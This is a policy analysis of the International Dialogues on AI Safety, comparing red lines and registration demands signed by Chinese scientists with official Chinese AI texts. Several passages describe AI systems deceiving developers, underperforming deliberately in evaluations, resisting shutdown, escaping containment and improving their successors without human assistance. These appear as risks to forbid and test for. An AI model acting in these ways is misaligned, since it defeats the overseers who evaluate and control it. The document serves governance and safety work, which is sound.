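# Chinese Scientists' Endorsements of International AI Oversight in Cross-Border Statements

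## The dialogues, the Chinese signatories and what counts as official policy

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and Western experts discuss how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and sign a joint statement on what governments and AI developers should do to prevent one. Five have taken place since October 2023. The best-known Chinese signatories are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy. They and their Western colleagues have asked for red lines (capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show), for registration of powerful models with governments, and for international bodies to coordinate and check safety work.

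The signatories act as individuals, and their statements bind no government. The Chinese government has its own growing body of speeches, laws and technical standards on AI. Readers need to know who signed which statement, and which Chinese texts carry the authority of the state, to judge whether the scientists repeat, go beyond or contradict their government's position.

### Who runs the dialogues

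Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who also holds the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023). FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, organised the event with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts policy discussions.

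Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that first meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, the American non-profit that now runs the series. The forum began as a project inside FAR.AI, which announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the separation was complete. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's new board. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Its funders include the Packard Foundation, an American philanthropy that lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

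The administration is therefore Western, but Yao and Zhang helped to start the series, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, was a partner in the 2025 meeting. This involvement makes it less likely that the Chinese participants merely lend their names to a Western agenda.

The five meetings were:

- **Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 18–20 October 2023:** the participants called for registration, audits and red lines shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
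- **Beijing, 10–11 March 2024:** they spelled out which red lines they meant.
- **Venice, 5–8 September 2024:** they turned to ways of enforcing those red lines, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank.
- **Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025:** they took up evidence that AI systems deceive their developers.
- **London, 17–19 April 2026:** they met at the Royal Society and addressed AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

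The Ditchley meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. IDAIS dates the meeting to 31 October, but that is the day of CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which places the meeting "earlier this month".

### How a statement comes about

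Participants write the text at the meeting. In Venice they spent the first half of the programme on it and then presented the result to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). One of these experts, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, also signed. In Beijing the scientists agreed on their text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. IDAIS, the organiser, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but does not identify them. The Shanghai participants also met senior officials and technology executives after their discussions. In London, drafting and signing took three days.

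IDAIS publishes each statement in English and Chinese, with the signatories' names and, for most of them, their posts. A signature shows that the signer could accept the whole statement, but not which clauses the signer proposed or merely tolerated for the sake of agreement. When Yao signs a statement with a passage on audits, readers can safely infer only that he does not object to audits strongly enough to withhold his name.

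Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between unofficial experts, often with officials informed, Track 2. IDAIS is Track 2, while the Bletchley summit was Track 1. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics to Bletchley, and China signed the resulting declaration, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* The US and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and no other for two years, until Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start one, according to Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article on US–China cooperation by a deputy director of Tsinghua University's security studies centre. IDAIS met three times during that gap.

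The tracks overlap somewhat. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice, and an official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development signed at Ditchley. No Chinese signatory listed for the first four meetings gives a ministry post.

### The Chinese signatories

Yao is dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI, both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Zhang is a chair professor at Tsinghua and founding dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research. He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reprints the London statement in both languages.

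Xue appears on the IDAIS lists as dean of Schwarzman College and director of the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), both at Tsinghua. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a report on a public meeting in Washington where he spoke, calls him the institute's dean. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology made him chair of a national expert committee on AI governance, an advisory rather than executive post.

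Three other Chinese figures each signed at least three statements. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, does not list a post when she signs. Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has served on the United Nations advisory body on AI. Zhang Hongjiang is founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory.

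| Signatory | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Signed | Signed | Convener; not on the list | Signed | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Not on the list | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Fu Ying | Not on the list | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not on the list | Unconfirmed |
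| Zhang Hongjiang | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not on the list | Unconfirmed |

It is unclear whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Venice statement. The organisers name him as one of the meeting's four conveners, but he is not among the signatories listed under the statement. A separate IDAIS directory, arranged by person, lists him as a Venice signatory. The directory is weaker evidence because it also lists McGurk as a signatory at Ditchley and Beijing, and the signatory lists for those meetings do not include McGurk. It would be unwise to base any claim about Zhang's views on the Venice statement alone.

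Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed the declaration. Neither that announcement nor the account by Zhang's institute mentions Xue in its text.

The remaining signatories from Chinese organisations come from companies, state-backed laboratories and universities:

| Meeting | Companies | State-backed institutes | Universities and non-profits |
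|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley 2023 | None | None besides Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang | None besides Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Beijing 2024 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Edward Tian Suning (AsiaInfo) | Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI) | Yang Yaodong (Peking University) |
| Venice 2024 | Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI), Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Yang Yaodong (Peking University), He Tianxing (Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua) |
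| Shanghai 2025 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) | Wei Kai and Hu Naying (CAICT), Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | Xu Wei and He Tianxing (Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua), Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong (Fudan University), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |

People from Chinese organisations, counting Fu Ying, made up 4 of 19 signatories at Ditchley, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Their numbers grew after Ditchley, but companies did not take part consistently. Zhipu AI, a leading developer of language models, had its chief executive on the Beijing list and its chief scientist on the Venice list, but nobody on the Shanghai list. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, appears once. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek signed at any of the first four meetings. The statements are much better evidence of the views of senior academics than of the views of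 the firms that would have to register their models.

The most telling newcomers in Shanghai are the two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology whose staff help prepare the ministry's policy. By contrast, the name of Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is not on the statement, although his laboratory was a partner in the 2025 meeting and IDAIS lists him among its prominent participants. Two of his researchers did sign. His reasons are not public, and he may only have missed a session.

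### Which Chinese texts count as official policy

Writers who want to show that Beijing takes AI risk seriously often combine very different kinds of sources. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, compiles remarks by the Chinese government and by "prominent figures". The collection is useful, but a professor's remark is much weaker evidence of policy than a speech by the head of state.

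Leaders' speeches and Communist Party decisions have the highest authority, because ministries take their direction from them. In 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution with the goal of "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", as quoted in the newsletter index Reletter. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). He urged his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in the translation that MIRI quotes. These texts are also the vaguest, because they show that the leadership wants oversight but don't specify which models it would cover or who would inspect them.

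Laws and ministry rules come next. Companies must obey them, so they are the best guide to what the state already requires in practice. One example is filing, in which providers submit public-facing AI services to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. However, not all legal provisions on AI impose new requirements. The clause on AI that legislators added when they revised the Cybersecurity Law created none, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

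Standards documents rank below laws but usually contain far more technical detail. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports. Officials have recognised the risks listed in the framework, but because it is guidance, companies do not necessarily have a duty to control them. Even standards documents can lack detail. Concordia AI notes that a standards body's guidelines for AI emergencies only briefly mention frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models.

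Expert commentary has the least authority. It includes think-tank reports, newspaper articles by professors and draft AI laws by groups of scholars, which are easy to mistake for government bills. Such documents still count as expert commentary when they come from state-affiliated institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly capable AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. Xi later mentioned loss of control by name in a speech, and by September 2026 China's AI regulator had flagged the same risk, according to Concordia AI. When sources conflict like this, the more authoritative and more recent ones should prevail.

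The signatories' writings should also count as expert commentary, whatever posts the signatories hold. Otherwise the comparison becomes circular, since the scientists would agree with "Chinese policy" simply because they had written some of it. The risk is practical, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the creation of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute, to years of effort by a small circle of policy entrepreneurs.

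A milder caution applies to Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation whose newsletters are among the fullest English-language records of Chinese AI policy. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. His signature is no reason to doubt Concordia's reports of what a law or standard contains, which anyone can check against the original, but its judgement of how seriously Beijing takes frontier risk is a participant's view.

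### Track, exceed, diverge

A demand in an IDAIS statement *tracks* Chinese policy if an official text already contains it, *exceeds* policy if it goes further in the same direction, and *diverges* if it conflicts with policy or practice.

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024), signed in Venice, made a demand that now tracks official policy. It asked every state to set up authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents. Xi's speech of July 2026 called for "early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted by MIRI. The similarity in content doesn't prove influence in either direction. The scientists signed almost two years before Xi spoke, so their demand may have exceeded policy at the time and tracked it only later.

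The same Venice text also contains a demand that exceeds policy. Its signatories suggested that states could enforce common safety measures with penalties, "such as conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". Xi has called for a "consensus-based global governance framework", so both favour global rules, but the scientists add a means of coercion. "Exceeds" is a better label than "diverges" as long as no official text rejects such penalties outright, though a strict reader might argue that a framework based on consensus rules them out.

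The scientists and official policy differ most clearly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so a developer cannot take back a release. The London signatories want a legal compact under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and delayed release, and they consider delay especially important for open-weight models. The Chinese government, however, encourages open releases. At the 2026 conference Xi again emphasised open source, and the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The conflict is limited, since the scientists would delay certain releases and not end open publication. It may also be shrinking, because China has since introduced export controls on AI, although Concordia AI concluded in October 2026 that they do not mean the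 end of open-weight releases.

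## Red lines: what the scientists would forbid and what Chinese policy forbids

At Ditchley in October 2023, the scientists called for red lines but did not list any. Five months later in Beijing, they listed five, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan all signed. Chinese officials have since described most of the same dangers in their own documents, but describing a danger is much weaker than forbidding it. A ban also achieves little if nobody can test whether a model has broken it. The scientists want both bans and tests, which goes well beyond published policy.

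### The five Beijing lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) first forbids any system to "be able to" copy itself or improve its own abilities "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so the line covers a model that builds a better model as well as one that copies its own files to another server. The words "be able to" make this a ban on a capability, so a system would cross the line by having the ability, even if it never used it.

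The red line on power seeking is different because a system must act to cross it. The signatories would forbid actions that "unduly increase its power and influence", but they did not define "unduly", and the scope of the ban depends heavily on that word. A trading program that earns money for its owner gains resources in a trivial sense. A program that opens cloud accounts without its operators' knowledge is presumably closer to what the signatories had in mind, but many real cases would fall in between.

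The signatories rule out systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and any breach of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Evaluators need a baseline to measure an increase. They can give one group of volunteers a model and another only a search engine, then compare the groups' plans, but someone still has to decide how large a gap counts as substantial.

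The cyberattack red line covers systems that can "autonomously execute" attacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A model that only helps a criminal write malicious code would not cross it, however much damage the criminal does. The compact that the London signatories proposed in 2026 would narrow this gap.

The deception red line is narrower than its name suggests. A system crosses it if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four. A chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not qualify, nor does a model that fools its testers once. The signatories wanted to protect the tests, because if a model can recognise an evaluation and deliberately do badly, a reassuring result on cyberattacks or weapons is very weak evidence of safety.

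All five lines are worded as limits on AI systems. Because a court cannot fine a model, lawmakers would have to turn each line into a duty for developers, operators or users. Zeng Yi, who signed in Beijing, allows for such duties in a paper on red lines and existential risk. He, Guan and colleagues propose constraining both advanced AI and the "related AI actors".

### How a red line would work

The Beijing signatories wanted governments and researchers to make each red line specific enough for an inspector to apply. For cyberattacks, regulators would first define "serious" losses, for example as ten million dollars (an invented figure, since the statement has none). Evaluators would then build a closed copy of a company's network, give the model a goal and no human help, and see how far it gets. The signatories wanted such methods to exist before there was a meaningful risk of a model crossing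 a line. They also asked for investment in automated evaluation and in red teaming, in which specialists try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour.

In Venice the scientists added early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. In the network example, a model that breaks in but cannot yet steal anything might reach the threshold. Its developer would then face stricter checks, while developers of weaker models would need only limited testing. The thresholds are set below the red lines so that regulators can act before a model crosses one, because tests are imprecise and a new model can be far more capable than the one before it.

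Developers must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a red line. IDAIS lists rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as possible evidence. IDAIS's Venice text would require developers to satisfy their domestic authorities, both for systems under development and for those already in use. Drug companies similarly have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

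The Ditchley signatories had proposed shutting down any AI system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. The Beijing statement put more emphasis on prevention. Registration would let governments stop dangerous models from being distributed or operated, and countries whose rules fell short of global standards in an international audit would lose access to markets. Losing market access is much the harsher penalty, because it would affect a country's whole industry, including developers who have done nothing wrong.

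The scheme's weakness is that developers have to prove a model will not do something. An evaluation shows what a model did under certain conditions, and someone may later get it to do more with better tools or instructions. Mathematical proof would remove the doubt, but existing work is far from achieving this. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference, describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory project to formally verify code written by AI agents. This means proving that a program meets its specification, which is far easier than proving that a large model will never seek power.

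A regulator would therefore have to accept some remaining doubt, and the statement doesn't specify how much. Requiring near certainty would turn the red lines into a moratorium on the most capable models. If a decent set of test results were enough, a developer could pass with a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has yet found. There is still a good case for putting the burden of proof on developers, since they know their systems best and profit from releasing them, but it doesn't settle how much evidence they should have to produce.

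### What "verifiable" adds

When the dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists thought the problem had become more urgent. They cited experiments and case studies in which existing AI systems had misled their developers or undermined safety controls. Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had described such risks largely as future ones.

The Shanghai signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' summary of the meetings. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. The change from the Beijing meeting is that other countries must be able to check compliance. A Chinese developer might satisfy a Chinese regulator with confidential test results, but an American official has no reason to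 trust those results, and the same is true in reverse.

Such checks could expose a company's most valuable secrets. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 commentary from Tsinghua's security studies centre, Dong suggests that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere could find ways to check independently without revealing model weights or trade secrets. A government that agreed to verifiable red lines today would therefore be committing itself partly to methods that still have to be developed. Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to take politics out of the technology altogether.

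The other change is an emphasis on behaviour. Concordia AI describes the Shanghai statement as demanding "behavioral" red lines, whereas three of the Beijing lines forbid a system to "be able to" do something. The Shanghai signatories warned of systems with both the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Propensity is how readily a model does what it can do, so a model might be capable of deceiving its testers but almost never try.

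A ban on behaviour would let developers keep a model with dangerous capabilities, so companies and governments would accept it more easily, but it gives less protection than a limit on capabilities. Evaluators can only estimate a model's propensity to misbehave from many trials in realistic settings, and a model may behave better when it can detect that it is being tested. A low propensity also does not help much once a thief or a careless user has changed the model. Capability limits are cruder but harder to get around, and it would be a mistake for negotiators to drop them because a ban on behaviour is easier to agree on.

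### Human control in Chinese policy

Chinese official texts address the same dangers in terms of human control. The broadest commitment is in the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which China's national expert committee on AI governance issued in September 2021. Under the norms, AI must always remain under human control, and people must be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with a system and halt the system at any time.

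This comes close to a prohibition. A model that resists shutdown would plainly violate the norms, whereas none of the five Beijing lines explicitly mentions shutdown. But the norms include no penalties and no test for whether humans are still in control. They are also poor evidence that the state and the scientists reached the same view independently, because Xue Lan chaired the committee that issued them.

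Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. He stated this as a goal but did not say which systems need a stop button or who should check that it works.

The clearest official red line concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and then-US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The Verge Today cites this agreement and the European Union's bans on certain AI uses as examples of existing red lines. The agreement is more definite than anything in the 2021 norms because it rules out handing one specific decision to a machine.

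The agreement between Biden and Xi still differs from the scientists' red lines in two ways. It restricts how governments may use AI, but not what models may be able to do. It also includes no way to verify compliance. An outsider can hardly tell how much a general relies on software when advising a president, so each side has to take the other's word. The agreement shows that Beijing will accept an absolute limit on AI jointly with Washington, at least when it gives up little and doesn't have to admit inspectors.

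China's defence ministry has since gone further in its rhetoric. TRT World reports that a spokesperson warned of "technological runaway" if algorithms gain power over life and death, and called for all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control. The word "relevant" leaves the ministry wide latitude over which systems this covers.

### The five lines in TC260's framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best official text to compare with the Beijing list because it covers risks one at a time. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024, six months after the Beijing statement. Four of the five red lines have some counterpart in it.

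TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) includes the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", and lists systems that acquire outside resources, replicate themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The list covers power seeking and the replication half of the first Beijing red line. But TC260 classes these as ethical risks, and its only technical measures for that group are filtering out discrimination and requiring emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Filtering for discrimination would not stop a model from copying itself, and emergency controls in a ministry would not help if the copying happened in a laboratory.

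The guideline on human control is similarly limited. TC260 wants AI products to "operate under human authorization and remain subject to human control", but addresses that guideline to users in key sectors. Its guidelines for developers cover ethics, data security, testing and alignment, and include no duty to prevent a loss of control. The Beijing signatories put the main burden on developers, who can act before a dangerous system has any users.

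The two texts are closest on weapons. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This is broader than the Beijing line, which mentions only design. TC260 also recommends that developers keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets and be able to trace how their systems are used, steps that the scientists left out. China is a party to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so part of this red line already binds the state, although neither convention was written with AI models in mind.

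TC260 treats cyberattacks mainly as something people do with AI. It lists automated attacks, vulnerability discovery and malicious code, and notes that all of these make attacks easier. Version 1.0 therefore covers criminals who use AI as an assistant, which the Beijing red line does not. It gives less attention to systems that attack on their own initiative. Its listed risks do not include deception by a model, and the nearest entry concerns the difficulty of explaining how models reach their outputs.

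| Red line | How TC260 describes the risk | Closest thing to a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Self-replication (version 1.0); recursive self-improvement (later text quoted by MIRI) | General duty of human control in the 2021 norms |
| Power seeking | Acquiring resources, seeking power, seizing control (version 1.0) | General duty of human control in the 2021 norms |
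| Assisting weapon development | Less expertise needed to make and use weapons (version 1.0) | Weapons conventions; TC260's advice to exclude sensitive training data |
| Cyberattacks | Automated and more efficient attacks (version 1.0) | Cybersecurity Law, which forbids people and organisations to attack networks |
| Deception | Deception as a model risk (later text quoted by MIRI) | None specific to models |

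Version 2.0, released in September 2025, took the loss of human control more seriously. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it showed growing concern about this risk and about the abuse of open-source models. China Daily (2025) reports that it includes a warning that AI may one day become self-aware and try to escape human control, and a new principle on preventing such a loss of control. The drafters also added remedies, including kill switches and the ability to return to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary that includes a translation of the official announcement.

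These are useful precautions, but a kill switch is for use after something has gone wrong, whereas a red line is supposed to settle beforehand what developers may not build. Version 2.0 also has the same modest legal standing as its predecessor, and the announcement calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee.

Its new grading system looks more promising as a basis for limits. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious" risk. The grade depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. To turn this into a red line, TC260 would have to state which test results put a model in the top level and what its developer must then stop doing. SESEC describes a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications as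 still in development.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese literature. Writers usually treat it as the opposite of control. The glossary separates two meanings. A system may stop following its rules or people's wishes, or people may lose the ability to direct and manage it. A model could fail in the first sense while its operators can still switch it off, so an official ban would have to specify which meaning it covers.

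The strongest official language on self-improvement is probably more recent and comes from TC260. MIRI quotes it as observing a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that includes "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI and the improved AI can then make further improvements. TC260 added that the speed and direction of this development might exceed human control. It also listed disobedience and deception among the risks of models, and covered industry reports of systems that resisted shutdown, deliberately underperformed in evaluations or escaped containment.

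MIRI dates the passage to September 2026, the month of version 3.0, so that version is the most likely source. MIRI first published its memo in April 2026, so the date could be a mistake for September 2025, which would place the passage in version 2.0. However, MIRI has since updated the memo, which also quotes Xi's speech of July 2026. Either way, TC260 has now named the two dangers on the Beijing list that were missing from version 1.0.

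The scientists' five red lines describe the same risks as later Chinese policy, but they go further in what they prohibit AI systems from doing. In a passage quoted by MIRI, TC260 says that self-improvement "demands attention and vigilance", but does not prohibit it. Even the more concrete advice on weapons does not specify a test result at which a developer must stop.

Some Chinese researchers have tried to fill this gap. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research. According to Concordia AI, researchers tested 18 leading models against these limits for an accompanying technical report. They found that no model had crossed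 a red line, but some reasoning models had crossed the early-warning indicators for self-replication and deception.

The results are old and provide little evidence about current models. The method matters more, because it shows that a state-backed Chinese laboratory can write down a limit and measure models against it. But the framework is voluntary, and it comes from two organisations whose people signed the Shanghai statement. It is expert work that officials could adopt, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

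Chinese companies' promises are less precise. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed safety commitments that included preventing risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI notes that the text does not define those risks.

### A model that improves its successor

Suppose a Chinese company asks its best model to build the next one. The model designs the experiments, writes the training code, selects the data and corrects its own mistakes. Two engineers approve the budget at the start and read a weekly summary. After three months, the new model outperforms the old one on most tasks. Nothing has leaked, nobody has been attacked, and no customer has used the new model yet.

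The Beijing line clearly applies to this kind of work, since the signatories included the creation of systems of "similar or greater abilities". Whether the company has crossed it depends on how one reads "without explicit human approval and assistance". On a strict reading, the work needs both approval and assistance. The engineers approved it, but reading a weekly summary is hardly assistance, so the old model has crossed the line. On a looser reading, the line forbids only work done with neither, and the company has not crossed it.

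The words "be able to" make the strict reading even stricter. If the old model could have done all the work alone, it had crossed the red line before the project began, even if twenty engineers then joined the team. The signatories may not have intended this, because it would forbid a capability that companies could use under close supervision, but it follows from what they signed. An early-warning threshold would help. For instance, regulators could require stricter checks once a model can complete half of the company's research tasks unaided, long before anyone has to argue about what "assistance" means.

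The company could comply with the Chinese framework much more easily. Version 1.0 would have it test the new model, write a detailed report and keep the option of returning to an earlier version. TC260 also wants systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity to be registered, but does not specify the threshold. Under the grading criteria of version 2.0, the new model's intelligence would raise its grade, but its lack of users would lower it, even though the danger in this case arises inside the laboratory. The company would satisfy the 2021 norms as long as its engineers could halt the training at any time.

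So the company could follow all of this guidance and still let the model build its successor. The scientists would require the company to show beforehand that the project does not cross the red line, which it could not do if the line is read strictly.

Others besides the IDAIS signatories are concerned about such a project. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told that year's World AI Conference that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", as Concordia AI reports. The Shanghai laboratory's framework already has a red line and a warning indicator for uncontrolled AI research, which TC260 could build on if it wanted to replace "vigilance" with a limit.

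## Registration and testing before release

A regulator can enforce a red line only if it knows which models are close to crossing it. The IDAIS signatories therefore asked governments to make developers report their most powerful models. At later meetings, they also asked governments to make developers test those models and justify releasing them. China already requires companies to file chatbots and similar services with its internet regulator and to test them before filing. But the tests are mostly for forbidden content, and companies do not have to file a model that the public cannot use.

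### From registration to delayed release

The scientists' demands changed considerably between 2023 and 2026:

| Meeting | What developers would report or show | When | What the authorities could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley 2023 | Models above a capability threshold, with risk assessments and predictions of behaviour | On creation, sale or use; for the most advanced models, also during training | Require independent audits; withhold approval |
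| Beijing 2024 | Models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold | Not specified | Stop a dangerous model's distribution or operation |
| Venice 2024 | A safety case, which independent auditors check | Before deployment; for the most capable models, also before further training | Make training or release depend on approval by independent experts |
| London 2026 | Results of tests for cyberattack capabilities | Before release | Delay the release |

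The Ditchley version was the broadest because it included "open-source copies and derivatives", so anyone who downloaded a powerful model and adapted it would have to register the result. According to CHAI's published text, developers would also predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. If a company predicts that its model cannot write working malware and an auditor gets it to do so in an afternoon, the regulator learns that the company does not understand its model. Auditors would also examine information security, since thieves could steal a model that its developer never meant to release.

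The document that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed differs slightly between English and Chinese, and the Chinese version is, if anything, stricter. In the English version, developers of the most advanced systems "should" satisfy regulators that the systems will not cross a red line. In the Chinese version they "must" do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds much more like licensing.

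In Beijing the scientists added training runs and a compute threshold. A company can estimate compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, before it starts, but it can learn a model's capabilities only by testing the model once it exists. A compute threshold can therefore give a government months of warning, though it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. A capability threshold measures the danger more directly but later. The signatories gave no figure for either threshold and did not specify whether companies should register a run before it starts. If companies register afterwards, the government gets a list of models but can no longer intervene in their training.

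The Venice signatories grouped registration with disclosure, incident reports and "tripwires". They did not define tripwires, but the word usually means a warning sign, such as a test result, that sets off a response agreed in advance.

Their main addition was the safety case, described in the text IDAIS published as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. A developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot break into a hospital's network, and support the claim with test results and estimates of how often its safeguards fail. For the most advanced systems, the developer would also describe its incentives and lines of accountability, such as who can overrule the safety team. Outside auditors would have enough access to staff, systems and records to check all this.

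The signatories supported audits more firmly than expert approval. Their statement says states "should mandate" tests and independent audits, but only that they "could require" independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or deployment. Even so, Yao and Xue Lan both signed a text that includes the possibility of outside experts halting a training run.

Developers would also keep monitoring their models after release. The signatories suggested automatic checks that shut a model down if someone uses it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case. This could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but users can remove the check from an open-weight model.

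The London declaration is narrower but more concrete. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for cyber capabilities, and a model that reached one would have to undergo testing and wait for release. Meanwhile, the developer would give vetted defenders early access so they could fix the weaknesses the model can exploit. For biological risks, the signatories proposed tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and early access for authorities to potentially dangerous systems. The text that Tsinghua AIR reprinted does not mention registration, safety cases or audits.

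They wanted a "legal compact" to make the cyber thresholds binding, but it is unclear whether they meant a treaty, a statute or a contract between governments and companies. The Chinese term, 法律契约, literally "legal contract", does not settle this. They also did not say who decides when a delay ends. This is a serious gap, because a developer losing customers will want an end date that a security agency may never be ready to set.

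### What Chinese companies must file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contain the basic rules. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. This includes providers who let other companies' software call their model through a programming interface. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning that it could spread opinions or help people organise, as a public chatbot could.

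Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so a bank can give its staff an AI assistant, and a laboratory can train the most capable model in the country, without filing either system.

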